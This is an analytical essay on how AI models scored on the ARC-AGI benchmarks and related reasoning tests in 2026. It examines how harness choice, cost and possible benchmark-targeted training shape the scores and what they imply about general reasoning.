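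Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the semi-private set and a different harness. The Decoder compared the two scores and reported that Sol was ahead. If the two settings had raised Sol's semi-private score in the same proportion as its public score, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private set, behind Opus 5.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as the easier set, but ARC Prize now describes them as harder in its testing policy and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. Sol's official scores fit the earlier description. Either way, a score on the public games is a poor substitute for one on the semi-private games.

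### GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. It published the cost of each run, which the table also divides by the 55 games:

| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: run cost | Standard: per game | Adapter: score | Adapter: run cost | Adapter: per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 | 98.6% | $17,332 | $315 |
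| Extra-high | 59.3% | $37,317 | $678 | 98.4% | $18,147 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | $740 | 99.9% | $18,817 | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | $874 | 98.4% | $19,285 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | $694 | 98.0% | $21,298 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | $905 | 96.7% | $23,457 | $426 |

Every run with the adapter beat every Standard run on both score and cost. Only two of the twelve runs are on the Pareto frontier: the adapter runs at max and high effort. High effort scored 1.3 points more than max, but that is less than one game, so chance could easily explain the difference.

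Altogether, the six Standard runs cost $240,167 and the six adapter runs cost $118,336. ARC Prize also found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, including those from public games. That comparison leaves out every game in which Astra got stuck with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize estimates that it paid a person $12.78 to attempt one game, and even the cheapest run cost about 25 times that per game.

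### Why less reasoning cost more

Models usually cost more on grid puzzles when they reason more. With the Standard harness, however, Astra with reasoning off cost nearly twice as much as it did at max effort and scored 27.5 points lower.

The cost of a game is the number of moves multiplied by the average cost of a move. More reasoning raises the cost of each move, but it can reduce the number of moves by a larger factor. In a hypothetical game with six levels, the median person takes 30 moves per level. One model works out how to play and finishes the game in 90 moves, half the median person's total. Another takes 60 moves to complete the first level, gets stuck on the second and makes 150 more moves before the cut-off. All 210 moves add to the cost, and the model scores 1.2% for the game.

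Those extra moves are expensive even if the model does little reasoning on each one, because it rereads the history every time. At Astra's list prices, reading a history of 175,000 tokens costs 17.5 cents if all of it is cached and $1.75 if none is, and output costs extra. Early luck can lead a model to waste more moves. In the ka59 replay that ARC Prize reviewed, Opus 4.7 completed the first level with a mistaken theory and then kept to it.

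Useless moves don't explain why Astra scored lower at low effort than with no reasoning. The Standard harness may explain it, because it can keep a model's visible reply but throws away its hidden reasoning. With reasoning switched off, a model has to do any working out in its visible reply. At low effort, it may do that work in hidden reasoning instead. Low effort may have cost less than medium because Astra got stuck sooner and the cut-off ended more games early.

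With the adapter, effort made little difference to the score, but cost still fell as effort rose. In the run without reasoning, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If the model wrote no hidden reasoning in that run, the adapter had none to preserve, so compaction or some other difference between the two harnesses may matter more than retained reasoning. ARC Prize could test this by switching on one feature at a time.

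### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

News coverage of Astra's launch often compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra earned that score with the Provider Adapter, while Sol used the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Constantin acknowledges that The Next Web, which published the article, had also made the mismatched comparison.

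The article's title overstates the opposite case. When OpenAI gave Sol the same kind of memory, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the semi-private games at every effort level. The adapter evidently needs a strong model to work well. Switching from Sol to Astra with the Standard harness added 55 points, and then changing the harness added another 37.

### The order of the leading models in December 2026

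By December the choice of harness decided which company was in front. Faisal reports all the scores below except Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's results page:

| Model | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's model leads by 11 points with the Standard harness. OpenAI's leads by two points without it, but that lead means little. All three scores in the right-hand column are within 2.5 points of each other, or less than one and a half games out of 55, so the test is saturated under those conditions.

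The Standard scores still span 31 points, so they are more useful for ranking models, but the ranking partly reflects how well each model writes notes. Fable 5.2's 11-point lead is therefore less informative for a company that plans to run an agent with full memory than for someone who wants to know how the models perform without it.

### Harnesses built for the games

The Provider Adapter contains nothing specific to ARC-AGI-3. Many researchers have built harnesses with these games in mind, and the most successful ones have a model write its own copy of each game:

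1. The harness records every grid and every move.
2. The model writes a program that predicts what each move will do.
3. The harness replays the recorded moves in the program and compares the results with the real grids.
4. Once they match, the agent uses the program to look for a winning sequence of moves.
5. The agent plays that sequence in the real game, and revises the program if something unexpected happens.

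Moves in the copy don't affect the score, but the agent still has to discover the rules through real moves, because a program based on wrong rules will eventually fail to reproduce the record.

Schema, a harness of this kind, scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the announcement that forum user westurner quotes. Its developers ran one model or setting first, then used a stronger one to replay any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. That rule can only raise a score, and it requires knowing the score of the first attempt.

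ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists similar systems with their costs. Entrants run the 25 public games themselves, so the last column divides each cost by 25:

| System | What it adds to the model | Score | Cost | Per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | A tested program of the game, written by a second agent | 100% | $2,986 | $119 |
| Retrodict | A requirement that each proposed rule explain the recorded moves | 99.9% | $654 | $26 |
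| baseline1 | A tested program of the game, used for planning | 99.0% | $400 | $16 |
| NOOA | Reusable code and saved notes | 85.1% | $332 | $13 |
| DreamTeam | Six agents with shared files and a program of the game | 38.1% | $18,000 | $720 |
| OpenClaw | Memory and the ability to run code | 5.2% | $2,912 | $116 |

Baseline1 cost $16 per game, about as much as a human tester and a small fraction of Astra's cost with either official harness, although Astra played different games. DreamTeam also had a program of each game, yet it cost 45 times as much as baseline1 and scored far lower. OpenClaw's result suggests that memory and code are not enough unless the model uses them well. However, the systems ran on different models, so the effect of the harness can't be isolated from the table.

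Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, acknowledges that an earlier agent wrote the game as a program, regularly simplified that program, and checked that it exactly reproduced the recorded moves. The agent's score alone could not show which of these three steps mattered.

A simpler approach, used by harnesses such as PRO-LONG, keeps the whole history in a file outside the conversation and lets the model search it. The model reads only the part it needs, whereas in an ordinary conversation it rereads everything at each move. Strands Agents, a software project that built an agent on the same idea, reports that PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness, with similar scores. The Strands agent wrote 734 scripts for the 25 public games, about 29 per game.

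### Do tailored harnesses work on unfamiliar games?

A high score on the public games may depend on knowledge that the designers built into the harness. The foundation demonstrated this in April 2026 by putting as much human knowledge as it could into its own "Human Intelligence Harness". That harness scored 95.3% on the public games when no model had yet scored above 1% on the official test.

The foundation had also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 and 0% on bp35. Without the harness, it scored 0% on both. The tr87 result shows that, given a suitable strategy, the model could read the grids and use the controls well enough to play.

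In this test, the harness helped enormously in one game and not at all in another. The Decoder describes the results as a success on a known game followed by a failure on an unfamiliar one, but tr87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had targeted. The two results therefore don't illustrate the sharp split the foundation reports between those three games and the rest.

The yearly contest is a better test of whether tailored harnesses work on unseen games, because entrants never see the fully private games. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest, which had 4,923 teams, with a score of 72.56%. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* reports that the Fields Model team finished 1.40 points behind, at 71.16%, and that an NVIDIA team came third, another 11.86 points back. These results contradict any strong claim that tailored harnesses fail on unseen games,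 though the entrants knew what kind of game to expect.

An earlier version of Tufa Labs' system, called The Duck, won a prize for the best open entry in June. ARC Prize said at the time that it ran Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough to run locally. The model played by writing Python code in a live session, and could view the board as a picture or text, or zoom in on part of it. The Duck dropped its oldest messages, much as the official harness did when OpenAI criticised it, but it also kept the game's state in Python variables so the model could still use it.

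Tufa Labs found that hand-built tools reduced the score and that letting the model improvise worked better. It attributed its gains to better base models and the use of pictures. Similarly, the entry that came third in June had one component that generated several possible moves and another that chose between them, but its best run had both switched off.

### What counts as a fair test

OpenAI argued that a benchmark never measures a model alone, because settings, prompts and harness all affect the score. It recommended comparing models with the settings used in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, because its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning available. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder also pointed out that ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older type of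 interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

Chollet answered by ruling out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. Retained reasoning and compaction meet these conditions. General coding agents with a searchable history are harder to classify, because the same software may be useful for ordinary work.

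Chollet conceded that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", since a gap between two models might come from their memory features. Giving every model the same minimal harness doesn't guarantee parity either. In December, scores were lower with the Standard harness than with the other harnesses, by 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 17 for Claude Fable 5.2. Perhaps Fable 5.2 lost the least because it writes better notes, which ARC Prize would count as a real strength. Or perhaps the other two models learned in training to rely on hidden reasoning that the Standard harness removes. Giving all three the same searchable record of their moves and reasoning would help separate these explanations.

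The adapter seems the fairer of the two official harnesses for comparing models with people, because a person who works out a rule on one move still remembers it on the next. The human testers could not run code, however, so ARC Prize treats Astra's performance in PRO-LONG as the combined work of the model and its tools.

ARC Prize at first allowed no harness in official scores because it believed a generally intelligent system shouldn't need help designed for the task. Since September 2026 it has published Standard and Provider Adapter results separately and labelled the harness. It still says a future general AI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions.

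The foundation also predicted in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best ideas from outside harnesses would move into the companies' own products, as step-by-step reasoning had done. Astra's behaviour in PRO-LONG suggests that models are taking over some of the harness designer's work too. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way around, then one for combat, another to predict the guards' patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

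## Which tests remain unsolved, and what this shows about general reasoning

By December 2026, AI systems had scored above 90% on each of the three ARC-AGI tests under at least one official set of conditions. Several other tests that people find easy remained unsolved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a model answers elementary questions correctly every time. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new grid puzzles. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presents ActiveVision, a set of picture puzzles.

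| Test and conditions | Leading score | Cost per task, where known | Human reference | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 93.0%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | $1.88 | 64% on average; 97% and 98% for two testers | Saturated |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 92.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | – | 60% to 75% on average | Saturated |
| ARC-AGI-2, offline contest | 91.25%, Fields Model, December 2026 | Up to $0.42 | 60% to 75% on average | 85% prize threshold passed |
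| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | $342 for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% | About 48% on average (public games) | Saturated |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | $475 for GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% | About 48% on average (public games) | Open |
| ARC-AGI-3, offline contest | 72.56%, Tufa Labs, December 2026 | – | About 48% on average (public games) | Open; $700,000 prize unclaimed |
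| Humanity's First Exam, one try | 96% to 98%, top five models, November 2026 | – | Easy for most people | Saturated |
| Humanity's First Exam, right every time | 92.4%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | – | Easy for most people | Open |
| ConceptARC-100 | 63.5% of grids, Qwen3.5-27B, November 2026 | – | 73% on the original ConceptARC | Open for the models tested |
| ActiveVision | 10.6%, GPT-5.5, July 2026 | – | 96.1% | Open in July |

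Even the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-3, at 73%, probably beats the average person, so the test is solved by that standard. It is still unsolved if the standard is a perfect score. No model has come within 18 points of one with the Standard harness, and Faisal reports that the $700,000 Grand Prize, which requires 100%, is still unclaimed.

### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of one question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

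Most benchmarks credit a model for a single correct answer. This one also has a stricter measure, which counts only consistent success across repeated runs and across the variations in a family. The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and could solve every family with four tries, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. The least reliable of the 18 models scored 80 points higher when given four tries than when it had to succeed every time.

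Much of the leading models' drop on the strict score follows from their ordinary error rate. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97<sup>4</sup>). The strict score is useful because it shows how a 3% error rate affects someone who relies on a long series of answers, but it does not reveal a separate weakness.

The error rate covers only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries in May and June 2026. Kelly and colleagues, who selected the questions, also wanted failures that would look absurd to people. A model that misses 3% of these questions would probably miss a smaller share of ordinary easy ones.

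Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helps far less with perception than with text. The list of categories includes analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", the category closest to ARC-AGI, but the final test has no such prompts. The exam is therefore good evidence that leading models still misread pictures, but it shows little about whether they can work out an unfamiliar rule.

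### ConceptARC-100 and ActiveVision

The original ConceptARC, from 2023, groups easy grid puzzles by 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count". Mondorf and colleagues wrote a program that creates new puzzles of this kind by combining a grid layout, a way of selecting objects, and an action to perform on them. For example, it might draw a hollow rectangle with markers in and around it, select the markers inside, and turn them green. The team generated 100 tasks per concept, reviewed them all by hand, and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

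Each task has three demonstrations and ten test inputs, whereas most ARC-AGI tasks have only one test input. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model, got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on 24% or more of the tasks. If correct grids were spread at random, a 63.5% success rate would give ten out of ten on only about 1% of tasks, so the correct answers must cluster. The model seems to apply the right rule in some tasks and an incomplete or mistaken one in many others.

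Scores also varied by concept. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the grids about finding a centre and 81% of those about extending something to a boundary, but only 40% of those about order and 33% of those about counting.

The team tested only open-weight models, so that others could reproduce the results, and the largest had about 120 billion parameters. "Unsolved" here means unsolved by these models, which are much weaker than the best available. Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra might do much better.

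ActiveVision tested leading commercial models of its time at their highest effort settings. Its 17 tasks, with five puzzles each, include counting separate regions and tangled loops. GPT-5.5 solved nine of the 85 puzzles, and none of the puzzles in 11 of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved three, or 3.5%, although it scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, where the grids are given as digits. Three people averaged 96.1% on ActiveVision.

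The test has only 85 puzzles, so the order of the models means little, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be chance. *An Exam for Active Observers* also reports that the six models mostly solved different puzzles, which suggests that their few correct answers were partly luck. The results predate GPT-6 Astra and its successors.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and its proof

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The same model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous graph theory problem from the 1970s. The conjecture states that every network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a collection of loops in which each link lies on exactly two loops.

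Alberto asked how a model that was "playing around with Erdős problems" could solve fewer than one in ten games that an ordinary person could beat. His question treats the score as the share of games completed, which it is not, but the model still did worse than people. The average tester scored about 48% on the public games by the same measure.

A low score is evidence that a system lacks an ability only to the extent that a system with that ability would have scored higher. Sol had to play without access to its earlier hidden reasoning, and even a capable mathematician would struggle to complete a proof if they forgot the reasoning behind each line after writing it.

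Trouble reading images, like poor memory, can hide a model's ability to reason. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the original ConceptARC puzzles both as text and as pictures. At medium effort, it got 77.1% of the grids right from text and 5.6% from pictures, or 29.2% from pictures when it could use Python to analyse them. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, but a substantial share of the rules they described from pictures captured the intended idea, so the 5.6% score understates how well o3 could infer a rule.

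A question can remain unsolved because its answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviews 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and finds that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. If those questions were typical, a perfect physicist would score about 84%, and a model that plateaued there would have no room to improve. The sample was not random, since it excluded questions with pictures and questions that only required recall. Wrong answer keys are less of a concern for ARC-AGI-2, where at least two people independently reached the official answer to every task.

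None of this fully explains Sol's low score. Even with its memory intact, it scored 38.3% on the public games, below the average human tester. People played without Sol's knowledge of mathematics or its ability to simulate hundreds of moves before making one, so Sol lacked or was weak in some other ability that people bring to an unfamiliar game.

*ARC Prize 2025*, written before Sol existed, argues that reasoning models work reliably where their training data cover the subject and the result can be checked. This could explain both the proof and the low score. Graph theory has a large literature, and a proof can be checked line by line. The games have no literature and often give no sign of progress until a level ends. If so, both results are accurate, but the proof measures reasoning in a well-documented field, while the low score measures exploration in an undocumented one.

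The paper adds that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way. This claim is harder to accept without qualification, because people who try the games have had decades of practice with objects, obstacles, keys and screens, and nobody has tested how they would do without that practice.

Two months after Sol's result, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. The next model of the same general kind could acquire whatever Sol lacked. A low score can be good evidence of what one model can do under stated conditions on a given date, but in 2026 it was a poor guide to what language models could do by the end of the year.

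### Right grids from unintended rules

In 2023, it was unclear whether models could solve ConceptARC puzzles at all. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell et al., 2023) found a large gap in basic abstract reasoning between people and the best AI systems. By 2025, o3 scored 77.1%, slightly above the 73.0% that people scored on their first attempt. Mitchell's group then began studying how the models were getting their answers.

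The group asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to give the rule as well as the output grid for each of 480 ConceptARC tasks. They sorted the rules by hand according to whether they matched the idea the puzzle was built to test, fitted the demonstrations in some other way, or did not fit them. In one task, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the least common colours, sort them by their code numbers, and output the second smallest. That rule fitted every demonstration and gave the correct test answer.

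An invented version of the puzzle shows how this can happen:

```
Demonstration 1      Demonstration 2      Test
2 5 8  →  5          1 4 9  →  4          8 2 5  →  ?
```

Both rules fit the demonstrations. On this test input, the intended rule gives 2 and Claude's gives 5, so the scorer would mark Claude's answer wrong. But if three different colours appear in random order, the second smallest is in the middle a third of the time, so the wrong rule would often pass a test with one input. The chance that it would pass ten such inputs is 1 in 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 59,000, which is a good reason for ConceptARC-100 to use ten.

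Across the benchmark, the best models gave the intended rule considerably less often than people did, even where their accuracy was similar. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* concludes that accuracy on text puzzles can substantially overstate how far models share human abstractions. A model might not have used the rule it stated, but the stated rule matched the model's grid in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked. One limitation is that people described their rules only for tasks they solved, so the fair comparison is between correct human grids and correct model grids.

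Defenders of the models can argue that an unintended rule is not necessarily bad. The researchers do not call such rules incorrect, only different from the humanlike abstraction that the puzzle targets. When colours are given as digits, sorting them by value is not absurd, and a solver that has never seen the coloured picture has less reason to reject the idea. This defence is strongest when the rule keeps giving correct answers. It does not justify a rule like Claude's, which would soon fail on new inputs.

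People also take shortcuts. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed one word in everyday problems about cause and effect so that the right answer changed too, and people and language models often failed in similar ways. When participants saw the same problems again, their accuracy in the two rounds was moderately correlated (0.60), so inattention and guessing cannot fully explain the errors. If people count as general reasoners despite such habits, shortcuts alone don't disqualify a model. But these problems were verbal, and on ConceptARC people used the intended ideas more often than the models did.

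Mondorf and colleagues provide a third kind of evidence by examining how models internally represent the tasks in ConceptARC-100. Tasks that involve the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, had similar representations even when their scenes and rules were quite different. The researchers interpret this as a sign of stable abstractions that carry over between tasks. The similarity would be hard to explain if models treated every puzzle as a separate pattern of digits.

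However, the clusters followed operations rather than ConceptARC's higher-level concepts, such as whether one thing is inside another. A model can also represent a distinction without using it to choose an answer. The low share of tasks with all ten grids right suggests that a model can have the abstraction without applying it reliably.

Even a system that uses the intended rules may be good at nothing else. Cognizant's small network, which scores about 76% on ARC-AGI-1, cannot process language, so it could not attempt most other kinds of test. The Tiny Recursive Model scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1. When Mondorf and colleagues trained it on generated ConceptARC tasks, it scored only 7.4% on ConceptARC-100, even though people find the concepts simple.

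A high ARC-AGI score therefore cannot establish generality on its own. The case for the generality of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 also rests on their ability to write software and prove theorems, and a high score on novel puzzles makes it less likely that they do so purely by recall. This argument is reasonable, but it depends mostly on the breadth of the other results. Training aimed separately at puzzles, code and mathematics could also produce high scores in all three.

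### Cost as a limit on intelligence or on use

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On its leaderboard, it describes cost per task as a key measure of efficiency, which it treats as part of intelligence. On this view, o3-preview's 88% on ARC-AGI-1, at thousands of dollars per task, was a lesser achievement than the same score would be at a few cents per task. The rival view is that cost limits who can use a system and how often, but not what the system can do.

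The best argument for the efficiency view is that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a system that searches blindly from a person who sees the rule at once. A very high cost per task is therefore a reason to suspect search.

Low cost alone is weak evidence of intelligence. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program with no neural network that looks for the shortest set of operations that explains a puzzle. It scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task, or $0.000035. Each solved task costs about $0.00026, roughly 250 times less than with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scores 61.4%. Case and Danger claim only that explicit rules can contribute to abstract reasoning. AlexNot combined with NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, scored 31.53% on the contest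 leaderboard.

Comparing costs only makes sense between systems with about the same skill. Even then, which is more efficient depends on whether one counts experience, measured in moves, or money. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many moves as the median person but cost about 25 times as much per game.

The number of moves is a closer measure than dollars of what Chollet meant by intelligence. But under his definition, every similar game in Astra's training would also count, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many there were. The published data therefore don't allow a fair comparison of Astra's efficiency with a person's.

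For judging risk, the capability view is more useful. Someone looking for a serious flaw in a widely used program needs to succeed only once, and a government or well-funded criminal group could pay far more than $4,560 for it. High costs also do not last. The result o3-preview achieved became cheap after about a year and a half, so its initial cost was a poor reason to dismiss the risk. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, falling costs are likely to widen the range of problems that society is willing to automate.

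Those who hold the efficiency view can point out, and risk assessors should take seriously, that extra attempts help most where a solver can check its ideas, as it can on the demonstration pairs. An expensive success on a puzzle is a warning about tasks whose results an attacker can test cheaply, such as breaking into a copy of a computer system, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks where each test is slow, costly or impossible.

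### Time from release to saturation

The ARC-AGI tests have lasted for shorter and shorter periods:

| Test | Released | Low score shortly before the rise | A score of 85% or more | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 5%, GPT-4o, 2024 | 88%, o3-preview, December 2024 | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% or less for every model compared, May 2025 | 85.0%, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | About 13 months |
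| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | March 2026 | – | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | 1.5%, Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | Not reached by 4 December 2026 | More than 8 months |

The last column makes the difference between the tests look more dramatic than the dates support. Once general models began to improve, they went from single digits to 85% or more in under a year on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The big difference was how long they took to start improving. Language models stayed near zero on ARC-AGI-1 for more than four years, while purpose-built programs climbed slowly from about 20% in the 2020 contest to about 54% in the 2024 one. ARC-AGI-2 appeared after OpenAI had shown that models trained to reason at length could do such puzzles, so there was no comparable delay.

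Despite years of access to the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, language models did not score highly on the benchmark until they began to reason at length. Long reasoning also raised their scores in mathematics and programming, so its benefits were not limited to grid puzzles. This favours general progress as the explanation for the fall from five years to 13 months.

The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is less clear. ARC Prize (2026) released the games on 25 March, but The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* notes that an early version had been public since the summer of 2025. Companies could have started preparing then. The adapter result came about 14 months after the preview, which is no faster than for ARC-AGI-2.

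Those who suspect targeting can also point to the scores from ARC-AGI-3's launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, although it solved 88.1% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks in Imbue's test. If its skill at grid puzzles reflected a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, some of it should have carried over to ARC-AGI-3's games. Claude Opus 5's later gain on ARC-AGI-3 was likewise much larger than its gain on Witness, whose games came from outside the foundation.

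The incentive to target ARC-AGI has grown too. In 2025, four leading companies reported ARC-AGI scores in the documents they publish with new models. That year's contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. Faisal counts 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries across the two contests of 2026. A test that receives this much effort would probably be solved sooner even if the underlying technology improved at a constant rate.

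The launch scores are weaker evidence than they look, though, because of how designers choose tasks. ARC Prize aims to build tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. Kelly and colleagues went further and kept only questions that some current model had failed. Scores on a test built this way are almost certain to start low, so they cannot show how well older skills transfer to unfamiliar tasks in general. A fairer experiment would generate new tasks by a fixed method, without checking which ones models fail, and test existing models on them at launch. Comparing those scores with later models' scores would help show how much the later models gained from practice on the format.

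At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, before the scores rose, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation also said then that saturating the test would not prove that anyone had achieved AGI. In September, it called GPT-6 Astra meaningful progress but not AGI. This was consistent with both earlier statements, so the foundation cannot fairly be accused of changing its criteria after seeing the results. However, targeted training could also have caused a rapid improvement.

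General progress and targeting probably both contributed, and they are hard to separate even in principle. If developers train models to explore thousands of varied games, the models may also get better at exploring elsewhere. Whether that is targeting or progress depends on how far the skill extends, which can only be measured on tasks the developers did not anticipate in training.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

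The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it targets an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a solver to create new ideas as well as apply known ones. In September, ARC Prize said that ARC-AGI-3 was too constrained to represent the real world, because its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals. ARC Prize was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

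The year's results in mathematics partly explain this change of subject. The foundation thinks leading AI systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Its examples are OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It believes these proofs drew on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 requires, which are finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. That would leave people only the task of thinking of the problem or the concept.

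A mathematician might object that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require new ideas. The objection matters for the test's design because the foundation will need to distinguish new ideas from new combinations of old ones. This problem didn't arise with grid puzzles, which have one correct answer. To score an invention, someone would have to judge both its quality and whether something like it was already in the training data.

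Choosing a human baseline for ARC-AGI-4 will also be difficult. In December 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. By that standard, AGI had not arrived in 2026, since ActiveVision was such a task in July and the best models still made mistakes on the picture questions in Humanity's First Exam in November. But ordinary people seldom invent anything important on request. If ARC-AGI-4 measures invention at a level that few people reach, AI systems could fail it and still meet Chollet's standard.

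Without a human reference, *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) calibrates its test with small language models, aiming to leave room for much more capable systems. Of the 151 items in its full set, 107 were valid. Qwen3-14B, the most useful of three reference models, certified 51 of them. The smaller Qwen3-8B certified only 32, because it could not carry out the hints or programs for complex items within its computing budget. The range of difficulty above the reference model may be wide enough to challenge leading systems, but the paper found that this range was bounded and contained few items.
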